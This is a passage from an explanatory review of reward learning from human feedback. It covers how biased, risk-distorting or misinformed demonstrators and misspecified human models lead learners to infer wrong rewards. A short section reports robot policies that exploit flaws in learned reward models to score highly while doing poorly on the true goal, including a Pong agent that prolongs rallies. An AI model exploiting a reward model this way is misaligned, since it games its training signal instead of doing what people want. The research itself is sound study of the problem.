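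A learner can also combine several kinds of feedback, but the same argument applies to what people say, because that is behaviour too. A second kind of feedback helps only if the learner assumes something about how it relates to the first. For instance, it might assume that people who drive badly can still recognise a good ride, which is much easier to defend than assuming that people drive well.

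### Learning the person's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer from data how a person plans, with only weak assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that instead attributes the delay to a bias towards short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

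Their learner trains a neural network to plan as the person does, then searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce the person's behaviour. One version first trains on the person's behaviour in 7,000 small grid worlds with known rewards. The other has no known rewards, but starts with a network trained to plan optimally, which in effect assumes that the person is nearly rational.

The simulated demonstrators included an optimal planner and five biased ones. Two of the biased planners overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Each planner had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The table gives separate averages for the six with noise and the six without. Each score is the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner got when it used the inferred reward.

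| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Both adaptive learners did reasonably well with every kind of demonstrator. When the second version started from a random network instead of an optimal planner, its average score was only 3%, as one would expect from the impossibility argument.

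However, learning the biases gave no advantage when the demonstrators acted without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best location still reveals where it is, and that this is enough to do well on these tasks. The exact planner did better still, so they conclude that a neural network's planning errors outweigh the benefit of learning the biases. This conclusion needs qualifying, because the exact planner did very badly when it wrongly assumed that there was no noise (second column). The method also needed thousands of demonstrations and assumed that a person has the same biases in every task.

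A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one, so a learner that knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational person.

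### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate answer this question for a learner with unlimited demonstrations in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The table shows their results for a learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model.

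| How the person differs from the assumed model | What the learner is sure to get right |
|---|---|
| Has a different rationality coefficient | The ranking of all policies |
| Takes the best action most often in every state, but otherwise errs in a different way | The best policies |
| In some states, takes a worse action most often | Nothing |
| Discounts future rewards at a different rate | Nothing |
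| Faces different dynamics | Nothing |

A wrong rationality coefficient, β, is the clearest case of a harmless error. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward weight, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers a reward twice as large but the same best behaviour. A wrong β can still do harm when the learner has little data, because it affects which questions the learner asks and how much it relies on demonstrations compared with answers.

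A learner that assumes people behave optimally cannot account for any errors they make. This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann-rational model, which allows for errors, even if it isn't accurate.

The discount factor is a case where a small error can be harmful. Suppose a person can go straight home for a reward of 1 or take a detour in two stages, each worth 0. With β = 1, they go straight home 73% of the time. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The learner wrongly assumes a factor of 0.85. It might infer that the first stage of the detour is worth −85 and the second +100:

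Value with the assumed factor: −85 + 0.85 × 100 = 0

Value with the person's factor: −85 + 0.9 × 100 = 5

The inferred reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly under the assumed discount factor. But under the person's real discount factor, that reward makes the detour seem better than going home. The two large rewards are a form of potential shaping, which cancels out only if the discount factor is right.

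In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that a learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in the reward it infers, however close the assumed discount factor or dynamics are to the true ones. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards score about 0.5.

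These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards can break the guarantee. In the example, the learner had to consider rewards of −85 and 100 to explain a choice worth 1. If it allowed only rewards between −1 and 1, the same mistake about discounting could change the detour's value by at most 0.05. A learner with a few sensible features may therefore be much safer than in the worst case. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but note that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

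They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they acknowledge that the basic proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, and few people may have such rewards. A more general version of the proof also covers larger rewards.

### Demonstrators who misjudge risk

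In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues studied a mistake that the Boltzmann-rational model can't represent. They asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Drivers who accelerated would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and those who stopped would pay a late fee. The researchers varied the chance of a red light, what participants were told about that chance, and how long they had to decide.

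Most people chose to stop, even when the light would turn red only 5% of the time and accelerating was the better choice on average. The Boltzmann-rational model never gives the worse action a higher probability than the better one, so the closest it can come to matching this result is to predict a 50–50 split.

Kwon and colleagues replace it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. For losses, a probability p counts as

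w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.69, an estimate from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the risk-aware model treats a 5% chance as about 11%. The full model also gives losses more weight than gains, and it predicted the drivers' choices more accurately than the Boltzmann-rational model. In a second experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm that used one of the two models to anticipate their actions. They worked more efficiently with the robot that used the risk-aware model, and they preferred it.

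Both experiments used known rewards to predict behaviour, so they didn't test reward learning directly. But suppose the late fee is $40. The expected cost of accelerating is 5% of $500, or $25, but a driver who treats 5% as 11% acts as if the cost were about $56 and stops. A learner that ignores this distortion can explain stopping only if the driver would pay at least $800 to avoid a ticket, and repeated stops strengthen this mistaken inference.

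Asking for more demonstrations at yellow lights would therefore amplify the error. A comparison between two certain outcomes, such as arriving late and arriving on time with a ticket, can avoid it because the person has no probability to misjudge. If the comparison includes a gamble, the answer is likely to have the same bias as the demonstrations.

### People who want a different driver from themselves

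For evidence on timid autonomous cars, Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu, Anca Dragan and colleagues. Participants drove in a simulator and later rated several driving styles as passengers. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred the style they thought was theirs, although they actually drove more aggressively.

Even people who drive exactly as they want to may want a different driving style when they are not in control. A perfect model of how they drive would then recover the wrong reward, and more demonstrations would not correct it.

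Comparisons between rides can correct this error, as long as people judge the rides as passengers. Asking people which ride is most like their own driving might also work by accident, since people in the study confused the style they liked with their own. But active querying corrects the error only if the learner doesn't give the demonstrations too much weight at the start. Otherwise it may stop before asking the question that would reveal the error, as with the cautious passenger who drove A three times.

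### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot's model includes the wrong set of options for a demonstrator. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. If the robot's model assumes the shopper saw both, the robot will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

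Suppose a cautious passenger doesn't realise that the car can leave as large a gap as in B, so they consider only A and Mid, and drive Mid. A learner that accounts for this would assign probabilities of 0.19, 0.35 and 0.47 to the hurried, balanced and cautious types. If it assumes that the passenger also considered B, it assigns 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29, so the balanced type looks most likely.

The error can be much worse. If heavy traffic leaves the cautious passenger no option but A, taking A is no evidence of their preferences. But a learner that thinks B and Mid were also possible assigns the hurried type a probability of 0.62 and the cautious type 0.08. In the extreme case that Freedman and colleagues describe, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the learner thinks they had, so the learner becomes confident in the opposite of what they want.

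Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. They varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot thought were available. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, so the robot's behaviour often didn't change. The results depended mainly on whether the person could choose the route that was truly best:

- If the best route was in both sets and one set contained the other, the errors cancelled out on average. Assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too many tended to make it underconfident.
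- If only the robot's set contained the best route, and the person had some options that the robot didn't know about, the loss could be about ten times as large as the largest loss for similar mismatches.

Another experiment used a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot assumed the person was also considering routes that stopped elsewhere. In this world, every route the person considered was long and crossed lava, so the robot inferred a very inaccurate reward. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and the robot's behaviour earned 0.67 less than it would have if the robot had assumed the right set of options.

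Comparison queries mostly avoid this problem, but actively requesting a demonstration may make it worse, especially if the learner puts the person in an unfamiliar situation. The person may not know what is possible in the state where the learner is most uncertain.

### Answers that judge decisions instead of rewards

Comparisons have a similar problem when people see short clips instead of whole trajectories. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Two clips of a car have equal total reward if nothing good or bad happens in either. Yet if the car drives towards its destination in one clip and away from it in the other, most people would surely prefer the first.

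W. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. If a clip starts in state s and ends in state s′, and the dynamics are deterministic, its regret is

regret = V*(s) − [reward during the clip + V*(s′)]

where V* is the most reward that the car could still collect from a state. Driving away from the destination has a high regret because it lowers V*. The researchers collected people's answers about clips from a simple driving game. The regret model predicted the answers better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

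The left-right example shows what happens when people answer by regret but the learner assumes total reward. Only being at L has any reward, which is 1. Going left has a regret of 0 and going right has a regret of 1, so with β = 1 people prefer the clip of going left 73% of the time. The learner infers that going left is itself worth 1 more than going right. There is nothing better to do at either L or R, so being at either has a regret of 0, and the learner infers that they are equally good. It has learned a shaped reward, which fails if the actions swap destinations.

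Asking more actively chosen questions about short clips would make the learner more confident in this reward, and none of the answers would look surprising. The learner can correct the error by asking people to compare complete trajectories with the same starting point. Both trajectories then have the same V* at the start and no reward left to collect at the end, so total reward and regret give the same preference. The problem also largely disappears for language models when people compare complete responses to a single prompt. Liu and colleagues explain that many methods treat each such response as a single decision.

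Regret may not always be the right model, because it assumes that people know the best that the machine could do, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar robot. In 2024, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed that people instead judge a clip by adding the reward in it to their own estimate of the reward that will follow. Under that model, a learner can recover the reward even if people's beliefs about the environment are wrong.

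### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

A learner can also infer the wrong reward when people answer exactly as it assumes. Suppose a cautious passenger prefers larger gaps, and in every comparison so far, the car that left the larger gap also braked more. A reward model that rewards braking predicts the passenger's answers just as well as one that rewards larger gaps, but a car that maximises braking will brake even on an empty road.

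Jeremy Tien, Jerry He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In several simulated robot tasks, they trained reward models that predicted new comparisons almost perfectly, then trained policies on the predicted rewards. Some of these policies scored highly under the reward model but poorly under the true reward. Policy training had led the robots into situations unlike those in the comparisons, and in these situations the wrong cause was no longer correlated with the right one. Irrelevant features, noisy answers and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

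Low error on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise, because those comparisons usually come from the same distribution as the training data and so contain the same misleading correlations.

Active querying suits this problem if the learner still considers both explanations. Suppose the car gives equal probability to a weight of 1 on the gap and a weight of 1 on braking. A question in which one trajectory has 2 more units of both features than the other provides no information, because both explanations predict the same answer. If one trajectory has 2 more units of gap and the other has 2 more units of braking, the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. A learner that maximizes information gain would pick the second question if the car can produce such trajectories.

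But if the learner has already settled on braking, it won't ask. An ensemble can have this problem when all its networks learn the same shortcut from the same data. Their predictions then agree, so a rule that selects questions by disagreement will choose other questions.

Asking people about the policy's latest behaviour throughout training gives some protection against errors in the learned reward, even when people do not answer as the model assumes, because they see what the policy does when it exploits those errors. Christiano and colleagues found that their method did much worse when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Later comparisons can correct this kind of error only if the person can see what is wrong in the clips.

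### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Most experiments on active querying use simulated people who follow the assumed model exactly, so they can't show how much departures from the model matter in practice. When Zhou and Biyik tested active questions with real crowd workers, the questions did no better than random ones, though this may be because the workers disagreed with one another.

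The usual response is to make the model more like people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try the reverse. They leave what people want unchanged and try to change how people turn it into answers, so that the answers fit either the total-reward model or the regret model. They tested three interventions in separate studies:

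- Showing people the total reward or the regret of each clip while they choose.
- Training people to use one of the two models, then asking them to compare clips without seeing those numbers.
- Changing the wording of the question.

All three methods significantly affected how closely people's answers followed the intended model. The first mainly tests what is possible, since it uses numbers that can be calculated only by someone who already knows the reward. Training is more practical, because a designer could teach people on a task with a known reward and then ask them about one with an unknown reward. Changing the wording of the question takes the least effort, and its effect suggests that some apparent errors come from ambiguity. "Which clip is better?" could refer either to what happened in the clip or to how well the car drove.

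In 2026, Merker and colleagues tested explained questions, a related approach in which the learner asks people to judge one feature and interprets their answers accordingly. In both cases, the learner benefits only if people follow the instructions. Training people to compare total reward also wouldn't help a passenger who misjudges how a ride would feel, or reveal that the reward model has learned to reward braking.
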